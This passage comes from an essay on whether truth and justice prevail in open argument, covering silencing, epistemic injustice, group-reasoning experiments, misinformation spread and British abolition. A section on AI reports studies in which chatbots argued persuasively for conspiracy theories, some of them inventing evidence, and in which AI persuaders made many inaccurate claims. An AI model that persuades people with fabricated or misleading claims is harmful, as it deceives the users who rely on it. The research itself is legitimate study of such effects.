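Brandeis's remedy for bad speech was more speech, which assumes that someone can provide it. The law professor Charles Lawrence questioned this in *If He Hollers Let Him Go* (1990), an article about racist abuse at American universities. He argued that a racial insult to someone's face is more like a slap than a statement, because it contains no claim to refute and often leaves the victim too shocked or frightened to speak. Lawrence tells of a gay student, usually quick with a retort, who felt sick and dizzy and could not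 answer when a stranger insulted him on the subway.

Such an insult can also silence people it wasn't aimed at. Suppose 30 students, ten of them black, meet to discuss their university's admissions policy, and somebody shouts abuse at the first black student who speaks. If the other nine then keep quiet, the abuse has removed nine speakers from the discussion without adding an argument.

Defenders of free speech answer that other people can condemn the insult, and that officials may stretch a rule against insults to cover unpopular opinions. Condemnation is an incomplete remedy, because the people who condemn the insult may not know what the nine students would have said. The risk that officials will stretch the rule is a good objection to broad speech codes, but a weaker one to the narrow rule Lawrence favoured, which covered face-to-face abuse of particular people and would have left students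 free to argue against the admissions policy.

The philosopher Rae Langton described another kind of silencing in *Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts* (1993). She started from J. L. Austin's observation that people do things by speaking, such as warning, promising and refusing. Suppose an actor sees a real fire during a play and shouts to the audience to get out. If they hear every word but think it is part of the play, he has not managed to warn them. Shouting louder would not help, because they would take that as acting too.

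Langton used this idea to defend the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon's claim that pornography silences women. If pornography teaches men that a woman who says no is playing along, a woman can say no, and mean it, without the man recognising it as a refusal. In that case she is free to speak but cannot refuse by speaking.

The philosopher Daniel Jacobson replied that free speech protects people's liberty to speak but cannot guarantee that listeners will understand them. He also objected that if the woman has not refused, as Langton's account implies, the man seems to have an excuse. Langton's defenders answer that sex without consent is rape, whether or not anyone has refused.

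That seems right, but her argument also needs evidence that pornography causes the misunderstanding and that men do not simply ignore refusals they understand. Even if pornography is the cause, other speech might help. A school could teach boys what a refusal is before they encounter one, just as a theatre manager could come on stage and tell the audience that the fire is real. Langton shows that a speaker cannot always solve the problem by saying more herself, but she does not show that only a ban would solve it.

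### Understood but not believed

A speaker can be heard and understood and still lose because of who she is. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker says a speaker suffers *testimonial injustice* when prejudice leads a listener to give her less credibility than she deserves. Fricker's main example is Tom Robinson in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a black man on trial for raping a white woman in 1930s Alabama. He testifies, and his lawyer shows that the attacker was probably left-handed, while Robinson's left arm is useless. The white jurors convict him anyway because they will not take a black man's word against a white woman's.

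A modest prejudice can reverse a decision. Suppose a juror starts out undecided and hears two witnesses contradict each other. The first tells the truth 90% of the time and the second 80% of the time. If the juror knows this, and nothing else matters, he should be about 69% sure that the first witness is right. If prejudice makes him think the first witness tells the truth only 55% of the time, he will be about 23% sure.

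Distrust is not always prejudice. A witness's past lies under oath, unlike her race, are relevant to whether jurors should believe her. Speakers can also get around some prejudice with evidence that nobody has to take on trust, such as a dated photograph. But such evidence is not always enough, since the jurors could see Robinson's arm for themselves and still convicted him.

Fricker proposes that listeners learn to notice their prejudices and correct for them. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson doubts that individual effort will be enough, since people often do not know when they are prejudiced, and she recommends changing institutions as well. For example, an editor can remove writers' names before sending articles to reviewers. This works for written arguments, but a court cannot easily hide a witness from the jury.

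### Habermas's standard

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas offered a way to criticise an unequal discussion without first deciding, as Marcuse did, which side ought to win. He described conditions under which only the "force of the better argument" would move people. Everyone able to contribute may take part, question any claim, make claims and express their wishes and needs, and no threat from inside or outside the discussion keeps anyone from using these rights. Habermas argued that people already assume something like this when they argue seriously, since nobody could sensibly claim to have convinced a group by throwing out everyone who objected.

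Suppose a landlord holds an evening meeting about a rent rise and gives each tenant five minutes to speak. Three tenants owe him money and are afraid he will evict them, and two others are at work. Nobody objects, so he concludes that everybody agrees. By Habermas's standard, the tenants' silence does not show that they accept his reasons. An observer can find this out by asking who was absent and who was afraid, without knowing whether the rent rise is fair.

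No real discussion fully meets these conditions, and Habermas did not expect any to. He meant them as a standard for judging real discussions, but they are not enough to determine whether a meeting with two absent tenants is better or worse than one with three frightened tenants. The political theorist Iris Marion Young also objected that theories of this kind favour people who have learned to argue calmly and in general terms. A tenant who cries while describing her damp bedroom may still be giving the most relevant evidence at the meeting.

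The standard also does little to show that truth will win. If only better arguments can move people, the better argument wins by definition, much as truth does in Godwin's account, where listeners must fully grasp it. But the better argument can still have a false conclusion if everyone's evidence is misleading. For some years Habermas explained truth as what people would agree on under ideal conditions, but he later stopped applying this account to factual claims.

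### Who ends up censored

People too weak to get a fair hearing are usually also too weak to control a censor. The *Abrams* defendants were poor immigrants. In 1960, an Alabama jury ordered the *New York Times* to pay a city commissioner $500,000 for libel over an advertisement that civil rights supporters had placed, which contained minor errors. The Supreme Court overturned the award in 1964.

Speech restrictions meant to protect minorities have also been used against members of those minorities. Britain made it a crime in 1965 to stir up racial hatred, and two years later a court jailed the black activist Michael X for a speech against white people. According to the civil liberties lawyer Nadine Strossen, white students at the University of Michigan accused black students of racist speech more than 20 times in the year and a half that a speech code was in force there.

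Critics reply that a list of abuses does not show how often they happen. A British court also jailed the neo-Nazi Colin Jordan under the same law in 1967, and 20 complaints could be most of the Michigan cases or only a few of them. Critics can add that a hostile government can use existing laws against speakers even without new ones. Officials in Alabama used ordinary libel law, which was not designed to protect minorities.

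These are fair points about narrow rules like the one Lawrence wanted, whose effects depend heavily on how they are worded and who enforces them. They do not apply to Marcuse's proposal, because he wanted officials to judge whole political movements while also believing that the authorities protect the established order. Rights of reply can be misused too. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, reported in 1975 that Democrats had used fairness complaints to pressure right-wing radio stations, and that Cook had worked with them. The historical record does not count against Fricker's view, because she mainly asks listeners to judge more fairly.

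### What equal speaking time would change

American broadcasting law requires a station that gives time to one election candidate to offer equal time to the others. The rule covers only the candidates' own appearances. In *Red Lion*, the U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that if this were the only rule, a station could easily avoid it by keeping all the candidates off the air and giving its whole schedule to the supporters of one side.

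Suppose a town holds a public meeting about whether a factory is polluting the river, and gives a resident and the factory's lawyer ten minutes each. This meets most of Barron's objection for the people in the hall, because they hear a resident whom the local newspaper may have refused to publish. It does not help people who rely on the newspaper, or someone who thinks the pollution comes from a farm upstream and is given no time to speak.

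Extra speaking time does not answer Marcuse's objection if the town has trusted the factory for 30 years, which is why he asked for more than equal time. Nor does it answer Lawrence's if the factory's supporters shout insults at the resident until she sits down, so the chairman also needs the power to stop them. If people misunderstand her, the extra minutes may let her explain herself, unless they misunderstand the explanation in the same way. If they distrust her because of her accent, they will probably distrust her just as much after ten minutes. A laboratory report on the water might help her more than another ten minutes would, provided that they trust the laboratory.

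## What happens to truth when people argue?

Aristotle, Milton and Mill predicted how people respond to arguments without running experiments. Psychologists have since given people problems with known answers, let them argue, and counted how many ended up right. On some problems the correct answer wins nearly every time, but on others people choose whatever most of them preferred before the discussion.

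### Puzzles that come with a proof

The best-known success involves a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1966. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to say which cards you have to turn over to test the claim that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

Most people choose E, or E and 4, but the correct answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would refute the claim. Nothing behind the 4 could refute it, because the claim allows consonants to have even numbers too. According to *Reasoning as a social competence*, only about 10% of people solve the standard version alone.

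David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the puzzle to 143 students in 1998. Nine percent of those who worked alone solved it, compared with 75% of the 20 groups of five or six. If one person in ten can solve the puzzle, a group of six will include at least one solver only 47% of the time, so the presence of a good reasoner in some groups doesn't fully explain their success. Some groups probably worked out an answer that none of their members had at the start.

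Students with the right answer seem to persuade others more through their arguments than through their confidence. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) showed people written arguments against their own answers, without indicating how confident the writer was. Many people switched to the correct answer, and hardly anyone switched to a wrong one. In group discussions, the member with the right answer usually convinced the others even when she was not the most confident.

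Mercier, a cognitive scientist, gives an example of the problems used in these experiments. Peter, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Henry, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Henry, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Peter is looking at her. It is tempting to answer that we can't tell, since we don't know whether Linda is married, but it is hard to follow this argument and still disagree.

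The psychologist Patrick Laughlin called such problems *intellective*, meaning that they have an answer people can prove within a system they all accept, such as logic or arithmetic. *Reasoning and Argumentation*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, calls the pattern Laughlin described "truth wins", because one member with the correct answer is enough to convince the group. The others must be able to recognise the proof, even if they could not find it themselves. Laughlin called problems that have no such proof, such as whom to appoint to a job, *judgmental*, and on these the majority usually gets its way.

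These experiments support the contest claim, but mostly for the kind of question Mill set aside when he said all the argument in mathematics is on one side. They also give some support to the understanding claim. After group discussion, many of the people Trouche and his colleagues tested could solve new problems of the same type alone, so they had not merely copied the answer.

Argument seems to matter in larger groups too. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that a surprising but correct answer spread when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

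Everyone in a puzzle group wants the right answer, which is seldom true in a political dispute. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Maciejovsky and Budescu removed the common goal by having people compete in auctions based on Wason's puzzle. The competitors learned as much as people in ordinary discussion groups. But they could see how much money their choices earned, whereas voters rarely get such clear feedback about their opinions.

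Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people in several countries to estimate how well groups do on Wason's puzzle. Every sample, including a sample of psychologists who study reasoning, underestimated how much discussion helps.

### Why listeners may reason better than speakers

Mercier and the anthropologist Dan Sperber have a theory that would explain these results. They think people evolved the ability to reason mainly to convince others and to avoid being convinced by bad arguments. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), they say people are biased and lazy when they produce reasons, but much more objective and demanding when they evaluate other people's.

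This laziness may be efficient. A speaker trying to persuade someone gains little by looking for flaws in his own case, because the listener will point out any that matter. If both sides do this, two biased speakers can together produce a fairly complete set of arguments, and a critical listener can pick out the good ones. Mercier concludes that reasoning works better with more debate and conflict of opinion.

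Trouche, Mercier and two Swedish psychologists tested the theory in 2016. They asked people to solve reasoning problems and explain their answers, and later asked them to judge other people's explanations. One of these was the participant's own, presented as someone else's. Among the people who did not notice, more than half rejected the argument they had given a few minutes earlier, and they rejected it more often when it was wrong.

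If the theory is right, it supplies the kind of mechanism that Aristotle's claim lacked. Even if two speakers are equally biased, the one with better arguments has an advantage before a listener who filters out bad ones. But most of the evidence comes from problems like Wason's, where a listener can find the flaw in an argument just by thinking. A listener who hears that a vaccine injured 3,000 people cannot tell just by thinking whether someone made up the number. People also judge arguments more harshly when they dislike the conclusion, which is why Mill put his hopes in the bystander.

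### Facts that nobody mentions

A listener cannot evaluate a fact that nobody brings up. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four of each. When every student read all of these points, 83% of the groups chose A, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong.

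In the other groups, each student read only two of A's good points but all four of B's. Together the four students still had complete descriptions of all the candidates, so they could have discovered that A was the best by telling each other what they knew. Fewer than one in five of these groups chose A, and most chose the candidate who had been ahead before they talked.

Psychologists call this arrangement a *hidden profile*. Stasser and Titus explain it partly by probability. In one of their examples, three people know seven facts that favour A and four that favour B. All three know the four facts for B and one of the facts for A. The other six facts for A are divided among them, two each. So each person starts with three facts for A and four for B, and prefers B.

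If each of the three people mentions any fact he knows with probability 0.3, a fact they all know has a 66% chance of coming up, because any of them can mention it, compared with 30% for a fact only one of them knows. On average, the discussion will include about 2.6 facts for B and 2.5 for A, even though there are nearly twice as many facts for A in total. Stasser and Titus also expected people to mention facts that support the candidate they already prefer, which would tilt the discussion further towards B.

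A careful member could still correct for this by counting the facts he knew rather than how often people had praised each candidate. He would hear roughly 1.2 new facts in favour of A and none in favour of B, so he would end up knowing roughly 4.2 facts for A and 4 for B.

Stasser and Titus said that A was best only in the sense that the available information favoured him. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, gave three-person groups a question with a correct answer: which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. These groups also talked more about what everyone already knew, but only the amount of *unshared* information they discussed affected how well they decided. A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had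 full information.

These results count heavily against the contest claim, because the discussions met most of the conditions its defenders set. Nobody lied, and all the members were free to speak. In the land valuation example, the farmer produced her documents because she wanted a high price. The student who knows something good about A has no such motive to share it, since he prefers B.

An advocate for each candidate might help. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found that groups using an advocacy procedure discussed more information, both shared and unshared, than groups without one. Disagreement can also help, as Mill would have expected. It was not enough to get A chosen in the 1985 experiment, but in 2006 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that groups solved hidden profiles more often when their members began with different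 preferences, even if nobody began with the right one.

### Statements that people have heard before

When a group keeps returning to the facts everyone knows, those facts may also become more convincing. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate how likely 60 plausible statements were to be true, in three sessions two weeks apart. Twenty of the statements appeared every time. Their average rating rose from about 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, whether they were true or false, while ratings for new statements did not rise.

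Knowing the truth gives people only limited protection against believing a repeated falsehood. In 2015 Lisa Fazio and her colleagues showed that repetition made people more inclined to believe that a sari is the pleated skirt that Scots wear, even if they could correctly name the kilt when asked. Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand found in 2018 that seeing an invented news headline once made it seem more accurate later. Repetition had no such effect on completely absurd statements, such as that the earth is a perfect square.

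The usual explanation is that people find a familiar statement easier to take in and treat this ease as a sign of truth. This habit may be reasonable if most of what people hear repeatedly is true, but on a disputed question it helps whichever side repeats itself more, whether or not it is right. The effect in any one experiment is small, half a point on a seven-point scale in Hasher's. Nobody in these studies heard a reply to the statements.

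### True and false stories on Twitter

The best-known evidence that falsehood has an advantage comes from *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018). It traced how stories investigated by six fact-checking organisations spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. The data covered about 126,000 *cascades*, each made up of an original post and everyone who passed it on, and involved about 3 million people.

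True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. A true story took about six times as long as a false one to reach 1,500 people. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted, even after the researchers allowed for differences between the people who posted them. People who spread false stories had fewer followers on average than those who spread true ones. Removing automated accounts did not change the main results.

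Vosoughi and his colleagues suggest that novelty is part of the explanation. False stories differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days than true ones did, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. This fits the earlier point that a liar can choose the most interesting story, although the researchers do not claim to have shown that novelty causes people to retweet.

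They also reported that false stories spread through longer chains of people than true ones, more like a virus than a broadcast. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, showed that this difference disappears when one compares cascades of the same size. If a true story and a false story each reached 100 people, nobody could tell them apart by how they spread (Stanford University, 2021). False stories had longer chains because their cascades were bigger, and bigger cascades usually have longer chains.

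A small difference in how readily people pass a story on can produce all of this. If each post of a true story leads on average to 0.5 further posts, the average cascade will contain 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ..., or 2 posts in total. If people pass on a false story 70% more readily, each post leads to 0.85 more, and the average cascade contains about 6.7 posts. Ten steps from the original post, the false story will have about 200 times as many posts as the true one, although both spread in exactly the same way. (These rates are invented. The calculation only shows how the differences could arise.)

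The reanalysis therefore leaves in place the main finding that false stories reached more people per cascade. But it removes the evidence that falsehood spreads by a special mechanism, and with it the hope that a website could detect false stories by their long chains. The chains are also partly guesswork, because researchers have to reconstruct them and, as *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) points out, have no record of the true paths to check them against.

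It is less certain how far the finding extends beyond these cascades. Fact-checkers choose which stories to investigate, and they never check most accurate news. Vosoughi and his colleagues tried to address this by having three students check 13,240 other cascades, and got nearly identical results. But true rumours were more likely to have over 1,000 separate cascades, each started by an independent post. A true story with 1,500 cascades of 20 people would reach as many people as a false one with three cascades of 10,000. An earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook found that the true ones had more shares per rumour.

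The study is also weak evidence about argument, because people often share things without believing them. The researchers found their main cascades by looking for replies that linked to a fact-checking site, so somebody had answered each of these posts, but most of the people who retweeted a false story may never have seen the answer.

Making corrections visible seems to help. On X (formerly Twitter), users can write notes that correct a post, and the site displays a note under the post if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. According to *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, these notes greatly reduce how much people engage with the posts. That supports Brandeis's remedy of more speech, provided the note appears in time.

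### The same speaker on both sides

A proper test of truth's advantage requires people who argue equally well for opposite sides. They are hard to find, but a single AI system can argue for either side. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person then discussed it in writing with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against the theory. In the first three experiments, a fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

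The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards. Participants began with an average belief of about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. Belief fell by 12.1 points among people who heard the case against their theory and rose by 13.6 points among people who heard the case for it. The difference in size between these changes could easily be chance. The standard version of GPT-4o produced similar results. In both experiments, people rated the arguments for the conspiracy as slightly stronger than the arguments against it.

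Truth had one advantage that doesn't show in the averages. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points towards rejecting it, while 7% of the others moved that far towards accepting it.

No opponent answered the chatbot during these conversations, so they test one-sided persuasion more than open argument. Afterwards, the researchers told the people who had heard the case for a conspiracy that the chatbot had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. Belief then fell 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. This is encouraging, but the correction came last, and the researchers announced which side had been lying. In an ordinary dispute, each side accuses the other, and the listener has to decide whom to believe.

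In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, whether it was defending a conspiracy theory or disputing it. Its arguments against the theories remained about as effective, lowering belief by 11 points, but its arguments for them raised belief by only 4.6 points. This was partly because the chatbot sometimes refused to defend the theory or ended up arguing against it. Even when it did defend the theory, it was much less persuasive than before.

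The rule against false claims was a truth advantage in the strict sense, and it worked without anyone telling the chatbot which conclusion was right. It resembles laws against fraud and perjury more than the licensing Milton opposed. But the rule required a speaker that could identify false claims and would obey it. When the researchers tried four newer models and allowed them to invent evidence, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the conspiracies anyway, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in them by 16 to 23 points.

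The rule against false statements did not eliminate the false side's appeal, because a speaker can mislead people with true ones. For example, a chatbot can accurately report that a government once ran a secret medical experiment on its citizens and leave out every way that case differs from the theory under discussion.

In the last experiment, the researchers also asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. The case against a conspiracy reduced the share of people who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while the case for it had little effect on their posts. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. These were mock posts, though, and the Twitter data suggest that real users are less careful.

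### Too many claims to check

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than the simple instruction. Models that made more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, which may help explain why false arguments do so well in these conversations.

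But the claims became less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The inaccuracy may have been a side effect of making so many claims. In one test, telling a model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive. This is weak evidence that lies don't help, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

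*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics and were paid to research them. The AI systems still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. Their advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared when the researchers limited an AI to messages of about 50 words at human speed. These limits also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

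A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so a person who faced 37 claims had about 23 seconds for each, including reading and replying. Unsurprisingly, few people could tell which claims were false. Listeners were hardly more likely to think a speaker had made things up when more of what the speaker said was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). People may be the demanding listeners Mercier and Sperber describe, but they need time and some way to check claims.

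These two experiments show that whichever side has the faster speaker has an advantage. They don't show that the false side wins, since most of the issues were questions of policy with no agreed right answer. In a dispute where only one side has an AI system, the advantage from speed could easily outweigh a modest advantage for truth.

The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI systems' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect, whether what it conveys is true or false. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test the claim that truth wins in the long run, and none compared open argument with censorship.

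### What the successes have in common

Truth prevailed most often when listeners could check an argument for themselves. Anyone can check the reasoning about Linda in a minute using only the information in the problem. But someone who hears that a secret document proves a conspiracy usually has to judge the claim by how plausible it sounds and whether they trust the speaker.

Somebody also has to state the decisive argument, and people can be more likely to do so if they think there is one to find. In 1992 Stasser and Dennis Stewart gave groups the same murder mystery, with the important clues scattered among the members. They told some groups that the clues were enough to identify the murderer, and others that the clues might not be enough and that they should choose the most likely suspect. About two thirds of the groups that expected a solution found the murderer, compared with about one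 third of the others.

An opponent with a stake in the outcome has a reason to bring out a missing fact, as in the land valuation, but may also forge evidence or make more claims than anyone can check. Opposition therefore helps truth most when something limits forgery, the other side has time to answer, and the same people hear both sides.

A criminal trial meets these conditions better than Twitter does. Each side has an advocate, witnesses who lie risk prison, and the jurors hear everything together. Yet jurors mostly face questions of judgment that nobody can settle with a proof, such as whether a witness is honest. In their 1966 study of American juries, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found that when a majority of jurors agreed on the first ballot, the majority's verdict prevailed about nine times in ten. Most verdicts are already settled when the jurors start arguing with one another,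 so any advantage truth has at a trial probably comes mainly from what the lawyers and witnesses do in the courtroom.

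## Does the claim cover justice as well as fact?

Groups do best on puzzles whose answers anyone can check, and few moral questions have such answers. Yet Aristotle wrote that both true and just things are naturally stronger than their opposites, and Mill cared most about free discussion in morals, politics and religion. If they were right, someone who argues for a just cause should have a better chance of winning than an equally skilled opponent.

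To test whether justice wins in open argument, we have to know which cause was just without looking at which one won. That is hard, because past arguments helped form our moral beliefs. Most people today think duelling is wrong. If its defenders had won every argument since 1800, most people might now admire it and count its survival as a victory for justice.

Slavery is therefore a sensible case to start with, because it is the best-known one in which almost nobody now doubts the answer. The people it harmed opposed it long before they convinced anyone else.

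### What a just cause might have in its favour

A just cause may have an advantage because most audiences already hold some decent moral beliefs. If a council wants to demolish a widow's house for a car park and pay her nothing, her lawyer only has to remind the councillors that nobody should take other people's property without paying for it. The council's lawyer has to explain to the councillors, who own houses themselves, why she is an exception.

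But an audience's shared beliefs can also help the unjust side. Suppose the townspeople believe that Roma families steal, and a councillor proposes to evict ten Roma families from a field. He can combine this prejudice with the sound belief that people may protect their property. Anyone who defends the families has to change what the audience believes about them before she can make her own case.

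Even good principles may leave open whom they apply to. In *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices* (2015), Elizabeth Anderson argues that white American abolitionists failed to persuade slaveholders by appealing to the Golden Rule and the equality of all people before God. A slaveholder could accept the Golden Rule and reply that he treated his slaves as he would want a master to treat him if he were a slave.

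Appeals to consistency might do better, because an unjust position often needs an exception that its defenders cannot justify. In *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, Kumar and May include consistency reasoning among the kinds of moral reasoning that can improve people's attitudes. Suppose an employer makes his trainees work unpaid on Saturdays, but would be furious if a client refused to pay him for a day's work. If a trainee points this out and the employer can't find a relevant difference, he may start paying them.

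However, people can remove an inconsistency in more than one way. Nobody can consistently believe that no person may be bought and sold, that Africans are people, and that Africans may be bought and sold. Abolitionists gave up the last belief. Some defenders of slavery in effect gave up the belief that Africans were people. The Virginian writer George Fitzhugh gave up the general principle and argued in the 1850s that slavery would be good for white workers too, which made his position more consistent but also worse.

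A just cause may also have better witnesses. Olaudah Equiano, who wrote that slavers had kidnapped him as a child in Africa, bought his freedom and published his life story in 1789. Bretherton, in *Equiano*, calls this story central to the abolitionist movement. British readers who had never seen a slave ship could read about what happened on board, and his testimony contradicted planters who claimed that Africans were content.

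But people on the unjust side can describe real losses too. When Parliament abolished slavery in 1833, it voted £20 million in compensation for the slave owners and nothing for the enslaved. True testimony can also support an unjust conclusion. A mother whose son was killed by an immigrant driving drunk may move voters to deport thousands of people who have harmed nobody. Testimony helps justice most when the people with the most to lose can speak and be believed, but colonial courts generally refused to hear enslaved people's evidence against whites.

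### Experiments with moral argument

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel had tried several times to write arguments that would make people give more to charity, without success. He and the psychologist Fiery Cushman then offered a $1,000 prize for an argument that worked. According to Schwitzgebel's account in Nautilus, they received about a hundred entries, tested 20 of them, and compared the best five with a passage from a school science textbook. Each participant had a one in ten chance of winning $10 and decided beforehand how much of it to donate. People who read the textbook passage gave $2.58 on average, while those who read one of the five arguments gave between $3.32 and $3.98.

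In the winning entry, Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer say that $25 can prevent someone from going blind from trachoma, an eye infection, and that most of us would pay $25,000 or more to save our own child's sight. They add that the suffering of children in poor countries must matter more than a thousandth as much as our own child's. This is an argument from consistency, since a reader who wants to keep the money has to explain why a distant child matters so little.

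The researchers later tested all 90 arguments they had collected on about 9,000 people. *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* reports that arguments were more effective if they mentioned children, described what a donation would do, or stressed that a small sum could do a lot of good. Answering objections was less useful. In an early analysis on his blog, The Splintered Mind (2024), Schwitzgebel found that arguments that answered objections raised $3.29, slightly less than the $3.45 raised by the others. That difference could easily be chance, but it does not support the idea that readers reward arguments for answering the other side.

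Six of the arguments asked readers to extend their concern for someone close to them to strangers in a similar position. These raised $3.85 on average, compared with $3.38 for the rest. The difference favors consistency reasoning, but six arguments is a small sample, and the most successful of them also mentioned children and the good that $5 could do.

*Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May 2022) found that a story about a child whom charity had helped raised donations by about $1, as some arguments did. The effect seemed to depend on how much the text engaged people's emotions and imagination. If so, an equally moving story should raise about as much for a charity that wastes the money.

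Argument can also change behaviour outside an experiment. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), 730 students read an article against eating factory-farmed meat and discussed it for 50 minutes. The share who agreed that eating such meat was unethical rose from 37% before the class to 54% a few days after it. The researchers could track the campus food purchases of 113 students. The share of purchases that contained meat fell from 30% to 23%, while it stayed the same among 226 students who had not taken the classes. Half the students also watched a film with factory-farm footage, but it made no difference to their opinions.

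These studies show that moral arguments can move people, but not that the just side has an advantage. The researchers did not test an equally skilful case for keeping the $10 or for eating meat. The stakes were also low, since a student can give up a burger far more easily than a planter could give up his fortune. Even long study of ethics may not improve behaviour much. The paper on meat cites earlier work that found ethics professors behaved no better than other professors on a wide range of measures, including giving to charity and stealing library books.

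### How Britain abolished slavery

In 1783 a London jury ordered insurers to pay the owners of the slave ship *Zong* for about 130 Africans whom the crew had thrown overboard. The court treated the case as a dispute about cargo, and nobody stood trial for murder. Fifty years later Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire. An essay from the Acton Institute suggests that this change, which spread to other countries, may be the most complete victory of a moral argument in history.

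There is a good case for this view. A small group in London began to campaign against the slave trade in 1787, and within a few years pamphlets, poems and sermons about its horrors were widespread (HistPhil, *New Works in the Field*, 2023). Some people changed their minds completely. John Newton had captained a slave ship as a devout Christian and seen no conflict between the two. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he came to regard his past with horror only after abolitionists had seriously challenged the trade.

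But the votes in Parliament are hard to explain by argument alone. In 1791 the House of Commons rejected abolition of the slave trade by 163 votes to 88. In 1807 it approved abolition by 283 to 16, although the moral arguments had hardly changed. Between the votes, revolution and war in France had first made reform look dangerous and then given abolitionists a new opportunity. In 1806 the lawyer James Stephen, grandfather of Mill's critic, helped draft a law that stopped British traders from supplying slaves to foreign colonies. Like Diodotus in Athens, its supporters pursued a just result by appealing to self-interest, presenting the law as a way to weaken Britain's enemies.

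Anderson uses British abolition to argue that moral progress depends on social movements. In her view, power biases people's moral judgment, so those who profit from an injustice easily believe it is right, and argument alone moves few of them. Opponents also have to make the injustice hard to ignore or expensive to continue. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions against the slave trade, and one leading campaigner estimated that 300,000 people had stopped buying West Indian sugar. In Jamaica, tens of thousands of enslaved people rebelled in late 1831. The authorities executed more than 300 of them, but the revolt convinced many people in Britain that slavery could not last.

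She is right that argument did not end slavery by itself, but petitions and boycotts depend on argument, since somebody had to give those 300,000 people a reason to stop buying sugar. Most of them owned no slaves and had little to lose, much like Mill's bystanders. Argument seems to have persuaded them, and they then put pressure on Parliament. The revolt is different, because a planter could see that slavery was becoming too costly without agreeing with the rebels. The revolt was also evidence that enslaved people were plainly not content, since the rebels risked execution to be free.

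Political pressure does not naturally favour justice either. In 1753 Parliament passed a law that let Jews born abroad become British subjects, but a furious public campaign led it to repeal the law within months.

Anderson also thinks people can test moral claims by trying new ways of living. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) treats the societies that abolished slavery as experiments of this kind, which tested planters' prediction that freed people would not work without the whip. But people disagreed about the results. When Jamaica's sugar output fell, planters called emancipation a failure, although many freed people had chosen to grow food on their own land. If only the planters had judged this experiment, they could have concluded that their prediction was correct. Anderson therefore argues that everyone affected should help to design and interpret such experiments.

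### Old arguments and new honour

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah noticed a similar delay in other reforms. In a passage from *The Honor Code* (2010), quoted in Crooked Timber's *How Moral Revolutions Happen (They Had A Nightmare)*, he writes that people knew the arguments against duelling, footbinding and Atlantic slavery long before these practices ended. He thinks the arguments took effect only when people's sense of honour changed. For example, educated Chinese turned against footbinding around 1900 partly because they felt it disgraced their country in the eyes of the world, and British workers came to feel that slavery insulted everyone who worked with their hands.

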